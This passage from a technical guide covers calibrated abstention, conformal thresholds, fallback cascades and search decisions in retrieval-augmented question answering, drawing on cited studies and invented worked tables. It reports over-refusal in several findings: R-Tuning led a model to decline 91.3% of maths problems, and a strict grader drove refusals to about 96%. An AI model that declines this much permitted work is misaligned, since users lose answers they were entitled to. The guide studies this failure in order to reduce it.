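The researchers also calculated each model's expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, at 34.1 points, compared with 58.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next.

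Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 39.1 in the confidence test doesn't fit well with its 67.9% accuracy in the main test, since a model that accurate would have an error of only 32.1 even if it always reported 100% confidence. The confidence test may have used harder questions or stricter grading. The overconfidence is clear, but its exact size is uncertain.

An overconfident score can still be useful, because a threshold works as long as right answers usually score higher than wrong ones. If right answers usually get 98 and wrong ones 95, a cutoff of 97 works well, but no cutoff will separate them if both usually get 95.

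Retrieved text also changes how reliable the scores are. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested models of about 7 billion parameters, using Llama in English and Qwen in Chinese. They compared stated confidence with agreement among 16 sampled answers. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better and a constant 50% confidence would get 0.25:

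| Passages in the prompt | English: stated | English: agreement | Chinese: stated | Chinese: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| Five useful, five irrelevant | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |

Agreement was an excellent guide when the prompt contained a useful passage. It was much worse when all the passages were irrelevant, which is when a builder most needs a warning, and in Chinese it was no better than giving every answer 50% confidence. These scores exclude refusals, but the researchers found that irrelevant passages also made the models decline many questions they could otherwise have answered.

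Semantic entropy is a more refined measure of agreement. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "doner" and "doner kebab" count as one, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across more groups.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with average token probability on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, without retrieval. Of the answers withheld for low token probability, 59.5% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. Semantic entropy requires several extra generations and comparisons of meaning.

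### Repeated answers and real variety

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *TruthRL* that sampling more answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and taking a majority vote increased both correct answers and abstentions on the CRAG benchmark, leaving fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues collected up to 32 answers per MSQA question and calculated two limits. The "best-of-N" score counts a question as right if any of N answers is right, and the "worst-of-N" score only if all of them are. They interpret the wide gap between the limits as unstable knowledge. Both scores stayed low on questions where the models knew little.

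A system can reach its best-of-N score only if it picks a right answer whenever at least one of the N is right. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of eight independent answers will be right 94% of the time, but the system will score below 94% if it sometimes picks a wrong one instead.

MSQA accepts only one answer per question, so if samples disagree, at least one must be wrong. BLEnD's questions about everyday life can have several correct answers. For Britain's favourite street food, it accepts kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips. If a model is asked ten times and gives these answers four, three and three times, its semantic entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups, and a strict threshold would withhold a correct answer. If the same model answers "hot dogs" all ten times for Azerbaijan, its entropy is zero, so the threshold would let a wrong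 answer through.

Even a model with perfect knowledge could appear uncertain on BLEnD. The dataset's most popular answers averaged only 3.16 votes out of five, so a model that imitated individual residents would give them at most about 63% of the time. A rule requiring 75% agreement would therefore reject many good answers.

The program can instead list the distinct answers and run one short check on each against passages about the right country. It then returns the best-supported answer, or several if the format allows. A small model may be overconfident in these checks too, so the builder should set the threshold using questions for which residents have marked every acceptable answer.

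Agreement between independent sources can be stronger evidence than agreement within one model. Suppose two independent sources are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over five wrong answers. When they agree, the shared answer is right about 96% of the time. If one source copied the other, the shared answer is right only 70% of the time. Two honest local sources may disagree because they describe different towns or generations, so disagreement is a reason to read them more closely before declining to answer.

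### Choosing a threshold on held-out questions

To set a threshold, the builder needs questions with known answers that played no part in building the system. The program answers them all and sorts the answers by score, as for a risk-coverage curve. The scores here are invented:

| Answers released | Score of last answer | Last answer | Precision | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
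|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Right | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | Right | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.91 | Right | 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.86 | Right | 100% | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 5 | 0.80 | Wrong | 80% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.74 | Right | 83% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.66 | Right | 86% | 6 | **5** | 3 |
| 8 | 0.55 | Wrong | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.43 | Wrong | 67% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | Right | 70% | **7** | 4 | −2 |

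At λ = 1 the system should release seven answers, so the threshold should be between 0.55 and 0.66. At λ = 3 it should release four, with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.86. The scores do not have to be true probabilities, because the held-out answers show how often answers with a given score are correct.

Ten questions are far too few to set a threshold for a real system. If the fifth answer had been right, the best threshold at λ = 3 would have fallen to about 0.6. Four right answers in a row are also weak evidence, since a system that is right half the time gets four in a row once in 16 tries. It takes 11 released answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that precision is above 75%, and 29 to show that it is above 90%. The chosen threshold also needs a check on fresh questions, because the best score in a table tends to be partly luck.

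### What a conformal method guarantees

Conformal methods use held-out questions to choose a threshold with a mathematical limit on errors. One of them, conformal risk control, can limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. Suppose a threshold releases e wrong answers on n calibration questions. The method allows that threshold only if

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit the builder has chosen. The extra 1 counts the next question as an error, to be safe.

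In the table above, a limit of 10% allows four answers to be released (1/11, or 9.1%), and a limit of 20% allows seven (2/11, or 18.2%). The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still produce a threshold that exceeds the limit.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If 18.2% of all questions receive a wrong answer and the system attempts 70%, then 26% of its released answers are wrong. The error rate among released answers is harder to limit because precision can rise and fall as coverage grows, as it does in the table. For more general risks of this kind, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) points to the learn-then-test framework, which keeps the risk below a limit with high probability.

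No such method can make a weak model answer more questions correctly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum share of questions that a system must decline. If a share μ of all answers would be wrong and the builder wants at most α among the released ones, the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

This minimum assumes that every withheld answer is wrong, so a score that also withholds some correct answers means more refusals. With α at 10%, the paper gives a minimum of 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model and 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model on a task that involves finding names in text. Mistral 7B answered 22.62% of MSQA's French questions correctly, so without better sources it would have to decline at least 75% of them to meet the same limit.

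The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new ones must resemble random draws from one pool. Suppose a builder calibrates on questions about the United States and Mexico, where answers scoring above 0.86 are right 95% of the time. For questions about Ethiopia, answers with the same scores might be right only half the time. The builder couldn't detect this from the calibration data, and the guarantee doesn't cover questions about Ethiopia.

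Even with a few Ethiopian questions in the pool, the error rate for Ethiopia can be far above the overall rate. If 90% of questions concern the United States and 10% Ethiopia, an overall error rate of 5% could mean 2% on the American questions and 32% on the Ethiopian ones. Calibrating separately for each country avoids this, but α = 5% requires at least 19 questions per country even if the released answers contain no errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but claims no conformal guarantee, partly because new questions may differ from the held-out ones.

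The limit also depends on who decides what counts as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* examines this problem for models that write database queries, where a lenient checker can label wrong outputs as right. On BLEnD, the error rate is much lower when an answer has to match only one resident's answer rather than the majority's.

### Training the model to decline

A builder can also train the model to abstain. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) identifies the training questions that the model cannot already answer, gives them a target such as "I don't know", and trains the model on these examples together with ordinary answers.

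This can make a model decline far too many questions. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) in this way on CRAG and then tested it on school maths problems. It declined 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Zhou and colleagues found that R-Tuning also increased needless refusals in models that use retrieval. Training with both useful and irrelevant passages reduced these refusals, though confidence and overall accuracy did not always improve.

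The choice of which training examples to label "I don't know" matters a great deal. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know". They chose those examples at random or because the text was insufficient, without checking what Mistral knew, and the other 80% still trained it to answer every time. Its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its errors rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

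TruthRL trains the model with rewards instead of target answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so λ is 1. The model answers each training question several times, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. This encourages abstention when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when right answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention averages −0.25, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely.

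The results on CRAG with retrieval, before and after training, were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% | 7.9% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 9.5% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |

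Errors fell by more than half in all four models. The smaller Qwen model gave 7 fewer right answers per hundred, but also 29 fewer wrong ones.

The grader in training is critical. When Wei and colleagues replaced a language-model grader with simple matching rules, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got none right. The rules had probably marked many good answers wrong, which made abstaining the safer choice. Questions about culture carry the same risk, because a dish may have several names and more than one dish may be an acceptable answer.

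Zhang, Wang and colleagues then asked whether models need to learn abstention at all. Their alternative, called TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly and leaves the decision to an external threshold. They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a method whose rewards adjust during training. In each comparison they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The table gives wrong answers as a share of attempts, averaged over three models and three question sets:

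| Trained method | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO without training the model. TruthRL beat that threshold, mainly because it had also learned to answer more questions correctly. When TAPS was also trained to answer questions, TruthRL's lead disappeared on average. TAPS with a probe did much better than TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but very slightly worse on the other two models.

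An external threshold is also easier to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining meant retraining the model, and in eight of nine cases coverage then varied by less than five points. Wei and colleagues saw a wider range on CRAG with retrieval, from 66% to 85%. The TAPS experiments had no retrieval, so they don't show which method is better for a system with retrieval. Accuracy training also made some of Llama's confidence signals less useful, so the builder has to refit the probe after any training.

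### Answering, asking or abstaining

Sometimes the user knows the missing fact. If someone asks "What do people there eat at New Year?", the system could ask which country they mean. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) separates these cases from questions that would remain unanswerable even after clarification.

Baidya first tried three pipelines built on an untrained Mistral 7B. The test had equal numbers of questions to answer, questions that needed clarification and questions to decline:

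| Pipeline | Questions attempted | Attempted by mistake | Mistakes as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 67.3% | 42.7% | 63% |
| Better search, re-ranking and self-checking | 78.7% | 51.7% | 66% |
| Rules for relevance, ambiguity and conflict, plus a sufficiency check | 54.0% | 33.8% | 63% |

The paper calls the third column the hallucination rate, but the numbers match a count of questions that the system attempted when it should have asked or abstained. If a pipeline chose questions at random, 67% of its attempts would be mistakes, so all three pipelines were barely better than chance at deciding what to answer. The rules reduced mistakes mostly because the pipeline attempted fewer questions. It declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable ones, even though it made a separate model call to check whether the context was sufficient.

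One rule measured conflict by how far apart the passages' vectors were. This is a poor test for questions about culture, because two passages that name different favourite foods can have very similar vectors.

Baidya then trained Mistral 7B on 9,000 examples to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, using facts from a knowledge graph. On a different test set, the model declined 58.1% of the questions it should have declined. It was much worse at asking, with an F1 score of 32.6%, compared with 71.2% for answering and 63.4% for abstaining. Accuracy was 78.4% on single questions but 25.6% in longer conversations, where a 512-token limit often cut off the earlier turns.

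These scores probably overstate how well the model would perform in real use. The trained model's input included a list of missing information, and Baidya's preparation process always left that list empty when the correct action was to answer. It also removed facts marked as incomplete from those examples and added them to the examples where the model should ask. The input therefore revealed part of the correct decision, which a live system would have to work out. In the abstract, Baidya also credits the trained model with reducing hallucinations to 33.8%, but the paper's results give that figure for the untrained pipeline with rules.

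## Ordering the fallbacks and choosing where to stop

When a check rejects an answer, the program can try another source or model before it resorts to NO_ANSWER. Engineers call a fixed sequence of such attempts a cascade, and the builder has to decide which attempts to include, in what order, and where to stop.

### Cascades and routers

A cascade over sources keeps the same model but changes the text in the prompt, which helps when the prompt lacks the right fact. The system might try to answer the street-food question from a web search first, then from the local knowledge base, and finally from the model's memory, with no retrieved text. A cascade over models passes the question from a small model to a larger one, which helps when the fact is in the prompt but the small model misreads it.

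*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) describes a router as picking one model per question before any answer exists and keeping to that choice. A cascade runs one model, examines the answer and then decides whether to run another. FLANS routed Chinese questions to DeepSeek and the rest to Mistral.

A router is fast because it runs only one route, but it has to predict the quality of an answer from the question alone. A cascade can judge the answer after producing it, but it must run the first stage even on a hopeless question. Dekoninck and colleagues combine the two in "cascade routing", which can skip stages and decides after each one which to run next. It improved performance by up to 8% on RouterBench, a test of choosing between models, and by up to 14% on a set of software repair tasks. They found that every version depends on good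 estimates of answer quality.

### When another stage pays

Suppose a stage answers m of the questions that reach it, and a share p of those answers is right. It adds mp right answers and m(1 − p) wrong ones, so the total score changes by

m[p − λ(1 − p)].

This is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is the same as for a single answer, but p is now the stage's precision on the questions that reach it.

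In an invented example, 100 questions go to a web search, then to a local knowledge base, then to the model's unaided memory. The counts include halves because they are averages over many sets of 100 questions.

| Stage | Questions reaching it | Right | Wrong | Precision | Pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 3 |
| Local knowledge base | 40 | 9 | 11 | 45% | 0.82 |
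| Memory | 20 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 25% | 0.33 |

The program declines the last 6 questions. The total score depends on where the cascade stops:

| Stages used | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 45 | 37.5 | **30** |
| Web search and local base | 54 | **41** | 28 |
| All three | **57.5** | 39.25 | 21 |

All three stages improve the score when errors carry no penalty. At λ = 0.5 the accuracy threshold is 33%, so memory has to be dropped. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and only the web search exceeds it. At λ = 3 the web search neither raises nor lowers the score.

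Overall precision hides the loss from the last two stages, as it does on the risk-coverage curve. Precision with all three stages is 61%, but the last two together lose 9 points at λ = 1.

Instead of dropping a losing stage, the builder can make its acceptance test stricter. If five of the local base's eight most confident answers are right, releasing only those eight adds 2 points at λ = 1. The rule is exact only for the last stage. Removing an earlier stage sends its questions to later ones, so the builder has to score the whole sequence again.

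A hundred test questions are too few for these decisions. With 9 right answers out of 20, the local base's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%, a range that includes the thresholds for both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

### Why later stages disappoint

Suppose the builder had tested the local base alone on all 100 questions, and it had answered 70 of them, 46 correctly. That is a precision of 66%, comfortably above the 50% threshold for λ = 1. In the cascade it manages only 45%, because the web search has already taken the easy questions:

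| Questions | Local base answers | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 that the web search answered | 50 | 37 | 74% |
| The 40 that it passed on | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All 100 | 70 | 46 | 66% |

A question about packed lunches is hard for both the local knowledge base and the web search because few people have written about them. A builder therefore has to measure each stage on the questions that reach it.

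Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found the same effect in cascades of models. The study tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five sets of test questions. Cascades of three or more models almost never beat the best cascade of two, and the largest average gain was 0.43 percentage points.

Bouchard then simulated confidence scores to find out why, measuring a score's quality by the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 50% for a useless score. Real scores in the selected two-model cascades reached 63% to 80%. When simulated scores reached 90% and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five sets. The gain vanished when equally good scores reflected how hard the question was for all the models, because the cascade then forwards many questions that the next model also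 gets wrong.

Retrieval sources may overlap less than models do. Two models trained on similar web text lack many of the same facts, whereas a collection of residents' replies can contain facts that no website has. This is a reason to add a different kind of source rather than another general one, though Bouchard's experiments didn't use retrieval and so don't test this.

### How a careless early stage blocks better ones

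A cascade never returns to a question once a stage has accepted an answer. Suppose memory comes first, and the model answers 90 of the 100 questions and gets 38 right. Even if the web search then got all ten remaining questions right, the total would be 48, compared with 57.5 for the original order of the same three stages. At λ = 1, the score would be −4, compared with 30 for the web search alone. The flow chart for FLANS shows this order.

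An early stage therefore needs a stricter test than the last one. The last stage only has to beat abstaining, which scores 0. An early stage has to beat whatever the later stages would have earned. If V is their expected score on the question, the early stage should accept its answer only when p − λ(1 − p) exceeds V, that is, when

p > (λ + V) / (1 + λ).

If the local knowledge base comes first and offers "doner kebab" with a 60% chance of being right, answering beats abstaining at λ = 1. But if the web search would get such questions right 65% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, V is 0.45 and the threshold for answering rises from 50% to 72.5%, so the program should pass the question on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the same choice, between a working model and a stronger one, as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the options at each step are to continue or hand over.

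The builder can estimate V by running every stage on every held-out question, including ones an earlier stage would have answered. Each stage also needs its own confidence threshold because retrieved text can change what a confidence score means (*BELIEFRAG*, 2026).

Putting memory last can also lose correct answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a search returned a wrong value that replaced a correct one from memory. In other cases, the search found nothing on an obscure fact, and the model gave an empty answer where it might have been right without tools. A final memory stage would turn some of these empty answers into correct ones but others into wrong ones, so choosing where to stop means weighing the two.

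### What searching does to unanswerable questions

Before ordering the sources, a builder has to decide whether every question should trigger a search. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with nearly 1,200 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out something essential, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" means the country or the US state. Each kind came with similar answerable questions.

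Nine models answered questions first without search, then with up to ten searches of a copy of Wikipedia. A language model graded the responses, counting a request for clarification as an abstention. Its judgments on abstention matched a person's in 84 of 100 cases.

| Model | Answerable: % right, without → with search | Unanswerable: % declined, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 43.3 → 64.2 | 53.5 → 49.1 |
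| Hermes 3 (3 billion) | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 56.1 → 67.5 | 54.1 → 53.2 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 |
| Average of nine | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 |

The two smallest models gained the most right answers from search but differed greatly in what they lost, even though one, Hermes 3, is a retrained version of the other, Llama 3.2. A builder therefore can't predict the loss from a model's size. Xie and colleagues report average relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

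Models did worst on questions that left out necessary information. They declined to answer 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. A cultural assistant will get many such questions because users forget to name the country, and a search for "what people eat at New Year" will always return some dish even when no country is given.

For the six models tested on several sources, live web search gave the most correct answers (72.3%, compared with 71.4% for current Wikipedia) and the fewest abstentions (46.5%, compared with 50.2%). A noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed more than tripled the computation per correct answer, because the models kept searching.

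#### Passages that report missing information

The content of the search results mattered far more. A language model sorted the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated none exists. The tested models declined to answer only 16% to 20% of the time when all the passages for a question seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all indicated that there was none.

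This experiment isn't fully controlled, because a question for which the search finds only denials may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. But the result fits the search-agent experiments of Chandradevan and colleagues, where an explicit notice of failure had a similar effect on Qwen3. Passages indicating that no answer exists made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved. They are rare in ordinary text because people seldom write down that something doesn't exist, for example that a country has no festival of a certain kind.

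#### Remedies and their price

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six of the models. Three changed the prompt by telling the model that abstaining is acceptable, giving it worked examples of abstaining, or having it first judge whether the question has an answer. The fourth added ten invented passages per question to the collection, each indicating that no answer exists. The last column is the sum of the tokens written, a quarter of the tokens read, and 500 for each search.

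| Remedy | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Preliminary judgement | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added passages | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Worked examples reduced right answers by 1.8 per 100 answerable questions and increased abstentions by 13.2 per 100 unanswerable ones. If the lost answers became abstentions, the examples are a net benefit at λ = 1 when more than about 12% of users' questions have no answer. The added passages helped least, and a builder could hardly write them for questions nobody has asked yet.

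Limiting the number of searches is cheaper still. With o4-mini, overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. It never went higher, even with 19 allowed, but the cost per correct response roughly doubled between three and 19. (These costs are several times those in the main results for the same model, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.) The models also searched more than necessary. On questions they answered correctly, they averaged 0.62 searches, about 70% more than the 0.36 that would have been enough.

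Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. A system that answers unrelated questions can avoid this by starting each one with an empty history.

### Letting the system decide when to search

Three methods established the idea of retrieving only when needed. *Self-RAG* (2023) trains a model to output special tokens that indicate when to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) trains a separate classifier to choose no retrieval, one search or several for each question. *L-RAG* (2026) points out that Self-RAG needs specially annotated training data, so a builder can't apply it directly to an off-the-shelf model.

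The third, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), is a cascade from a local collection to the web. A small evaluator scores each local passage from −1 to 1. If any passage scores above an upper threshold, the system extracts the useful parts. If all score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both sources. According to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the original thresholds for one question set were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded its local passages only when all of them scored close to the minimum.

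Later comparisons have been less kind to elaborate methods. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, all with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). Simple uncertainty scores, such as the average entropy of the answer's tokens, did about as well as the complex systems and needed at most two model calls per question. One complex system made more than 50. Three of the six question sets show how much there was to gain:

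| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Adaptive-RAG | Best uncertainty score | Its searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 0.99 |

Retrieval hurt on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer the most questions without it, as the gain-loss formula predicts. Skipping most searches helped there, but on HotpotQA the method skipped almost none when it used the best score. The best-score column slightly overstates the method's performance, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best of 27 scores separately for each set of 500 questions.

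*URAG* (2026) reports a similar result for Self-RAG with the same Llama model. Self-RAG raised accuracy on the CRAG benchmark from 55% to 63%, but a simpler method called Fusion reached 66%.

With newer large models the benefit is small too. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and their confidence in it, and retrieved passages only when the confidence was below a threshold. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 when always retrieving and 0.483 with this method. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant in 15 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The method retrieved 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28% more tokens, because of the provisional answers.

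Small models have even less reason to skip a search. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained small models searched less often than large ones, although they knew less. When trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters answered from memory the 5% of search queries they were most confident about, their HotpotQA scores fell by 4.8 to 9.0 points, compared with 0.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. A question can take two or three searches, so one bad guess ruins the steps that follow it.

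To fix this, they trained the small model only on examples in which a larger one looked up every fact. The small model's HotpotQA score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, close to the 58.2 of an 8-billion-parameter model without this training. When trained on the larger model's ordinary behaviour, which included answers from memory, the small model scored only 47.9.

Leaving the decision to the model is also risky because it may not search when it needs to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models questions about news from after their training. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions, getting 38 of those right, and abstained on 90 others without searching. Its prompt had told it to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a fault in the code, so the comparison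 between models is uneven. But even the two models that searched most readily did so less reliably when the question lacked a year or a word such as "recent", and questions about breakfast or school lunches rarely contain either.

For a small model answering questions about everyday life, ordinary code should therefore start the search every time. Over-searching is mainly a problem with unanswerable questions, and Liu and colleagues used no such questions. A short check before the search can handle many of them by asking the user for a missing detail, such as the country, or by pointing out a false premise, so only the rest go to the search engine.

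### Passing hard questions to a larger model

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* credits the FrugalGPT system with introducing learned cascades of models. FrugalGPT queries models from cheapest to most expensive and stops when an answer scores high enough. In Bouchard's experiments, the best two-model cascade was 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model for the same budget, with the largest gain on SimpleQA.

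A cascade can also save money by abstaining before it calls the large model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) give the small model two confidence thresholds. It answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the question to the large model if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower. This works because models tend to fail on the same questions, so very low confidence from the small model predicts that the large one would abstain too.

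They compared this with letting only the final model abstain, using 16 pairs of models and six sets of tasks:

| Average result | Final model abstains | Either model can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 13.7% | 13.0% |
| Change in cost | – | −13.0% |
| Change in abstentions | – | +4.1 points |
| Change in overall loss | – | −2.2% |

The overall loss combines errors, cost and abstentions, averaged over many possible preferences. It fell on five of the six sets but rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA, the set most like the questions considered here.

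Zellinger and colleagues describe the change as a more effective use of abstention, but the number of right answers fell. If the error rates are shares of all questions, as in the loss they minimise, then per 100 questions wrong answers fell by 0.7, abstentions rose by 4.1 and right answers fell by 3.4. That improves the score only if λ is above about 5, so the main benefit of early abstention is lower cost.

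Abstaining early makes more sense when the fallbacks are larger models than when they are other sources. If a small model is unsure about Ethiopian school lunches, a larger model may well be unsure too, but a web search or a resident's reply could still provide the answer. Low confidence in a closed-book answer is therefore a reason to search. The program should abstain early only when no source could help, as with a question about a future event.

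### Privacy and delay

If the local base goes before the web search, only the questions it can't answer leave the user's machine, instead of all of them. Suppose that, in the invented example, a strict local stage answers 30 questions, 21 of them correctly, and the web search then answers 38 of the other 70, 26 of them correctly. Together they get 47 right and 21 wrong, which scores 26 at λ = 1, compared with 30 for the web search alone. Some users would gladly give up those 4 points to keep questions about family or religion private, and a router could keep those topics local while sending questions about street food to the web.

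Local search takes almost no time. *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026) reports searching 5,357 English passages for a question in Twi, a language of Ghana, in 18 milliseconds on a single graphics card. The web searches in the Kazakh study took about 1.1 seconds. The larger delay often comes from the model, which has to process the retrieved text. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) timed three small models on telecommunications questions, excluding search time, and they were always fastest when answering without retrieved text.

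Putting the quicker stage first doesn't necessarily make the system quicker. Suppose a local attempt takes 2.0 seconds, including generation, and a web attempt 3.1. If the local stage accepts a share a of all questions when it goes first, the average delay is 2.0 + (1 − a) × 3.1. If the web stage goes first and accepts a share b, it is 3.1 + (1 − b) × 2.0. The local base should go first only if

a / 2.0 > b / 3.1.

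When the web search answers 60% of questions, the local base has to answer at least 39% to save time. The strict local stage above answers only 30%, so it improves privacy but lengthens the average wait.

The program can avoid most of the wait for web results by fetching them while the model works on the local passages. This gives up privacy, since every question then goes to the search engine whether or not the program needs the results.

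## Testing whether the system works

A builder has to compare several versions of the system on the same questions to find out whether each source, threshold and fallback improves the answers. The finished system's total score can't show this, because errors caused by the local knowledge base may cancel out the gains from web search.

### The test plan

1. Use fresh questions from residents, as in the knowledge-base audit, and keep them off the public web.
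2. Run every question closed-book, with the local knowledge base alone, with web search alone, and through the full cascade. Keep the model, the prompt and the NO_ANSWER rule the same throughout.
3. Save each raw output with the passages and search results behind it. Live search results change from day to day, so without a saved copy nobody can repeat the test.
4. Mark every output as right, wrong or declined.
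5. Run one version twice without changing anything. Any difference between the two runs is noise. When Chen and colleagues checked 15 models on MSQA, a model's score typically varied by 0.8 points from run to run.
6. Count the results by country and by question type, such as food, family or work.
7. Compare the versions question by question.

The result is a table with one row per question. In this invented example, the cascade tries the local knowledge base first and searches the web only if the local stage declines:

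| Question | Closed book | Local base | Web search | Full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street food, Azerbaijan | Wrong | Declined | Right | Right |
| School snack, Mexico | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Dinner time, Ethiopia | Declined | Wrong | Declined | Wrong |
| Family holiday, South Korea | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Web search alone gets three of the four questions right and declines to answer the fourth. The cascade gets two right and two wrong. Both errors come from the local knowledge base, which would not be clear from the cascade's total alone.

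Because every stage has answered every question, the builder can also calculate the score for a different stage order or threshold without running the model again. The builder should still run the chosen cascade once from end to end, since faults are often in the code that connects the stages.

Results for a single country are much less precise than the overall result. MSQA, for example, has only 80 questions in Spanish, so a score of 50% on them has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,064 questions are too few for detailed analysis of one topic in one language.

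### Judging a difference from the answers that changed

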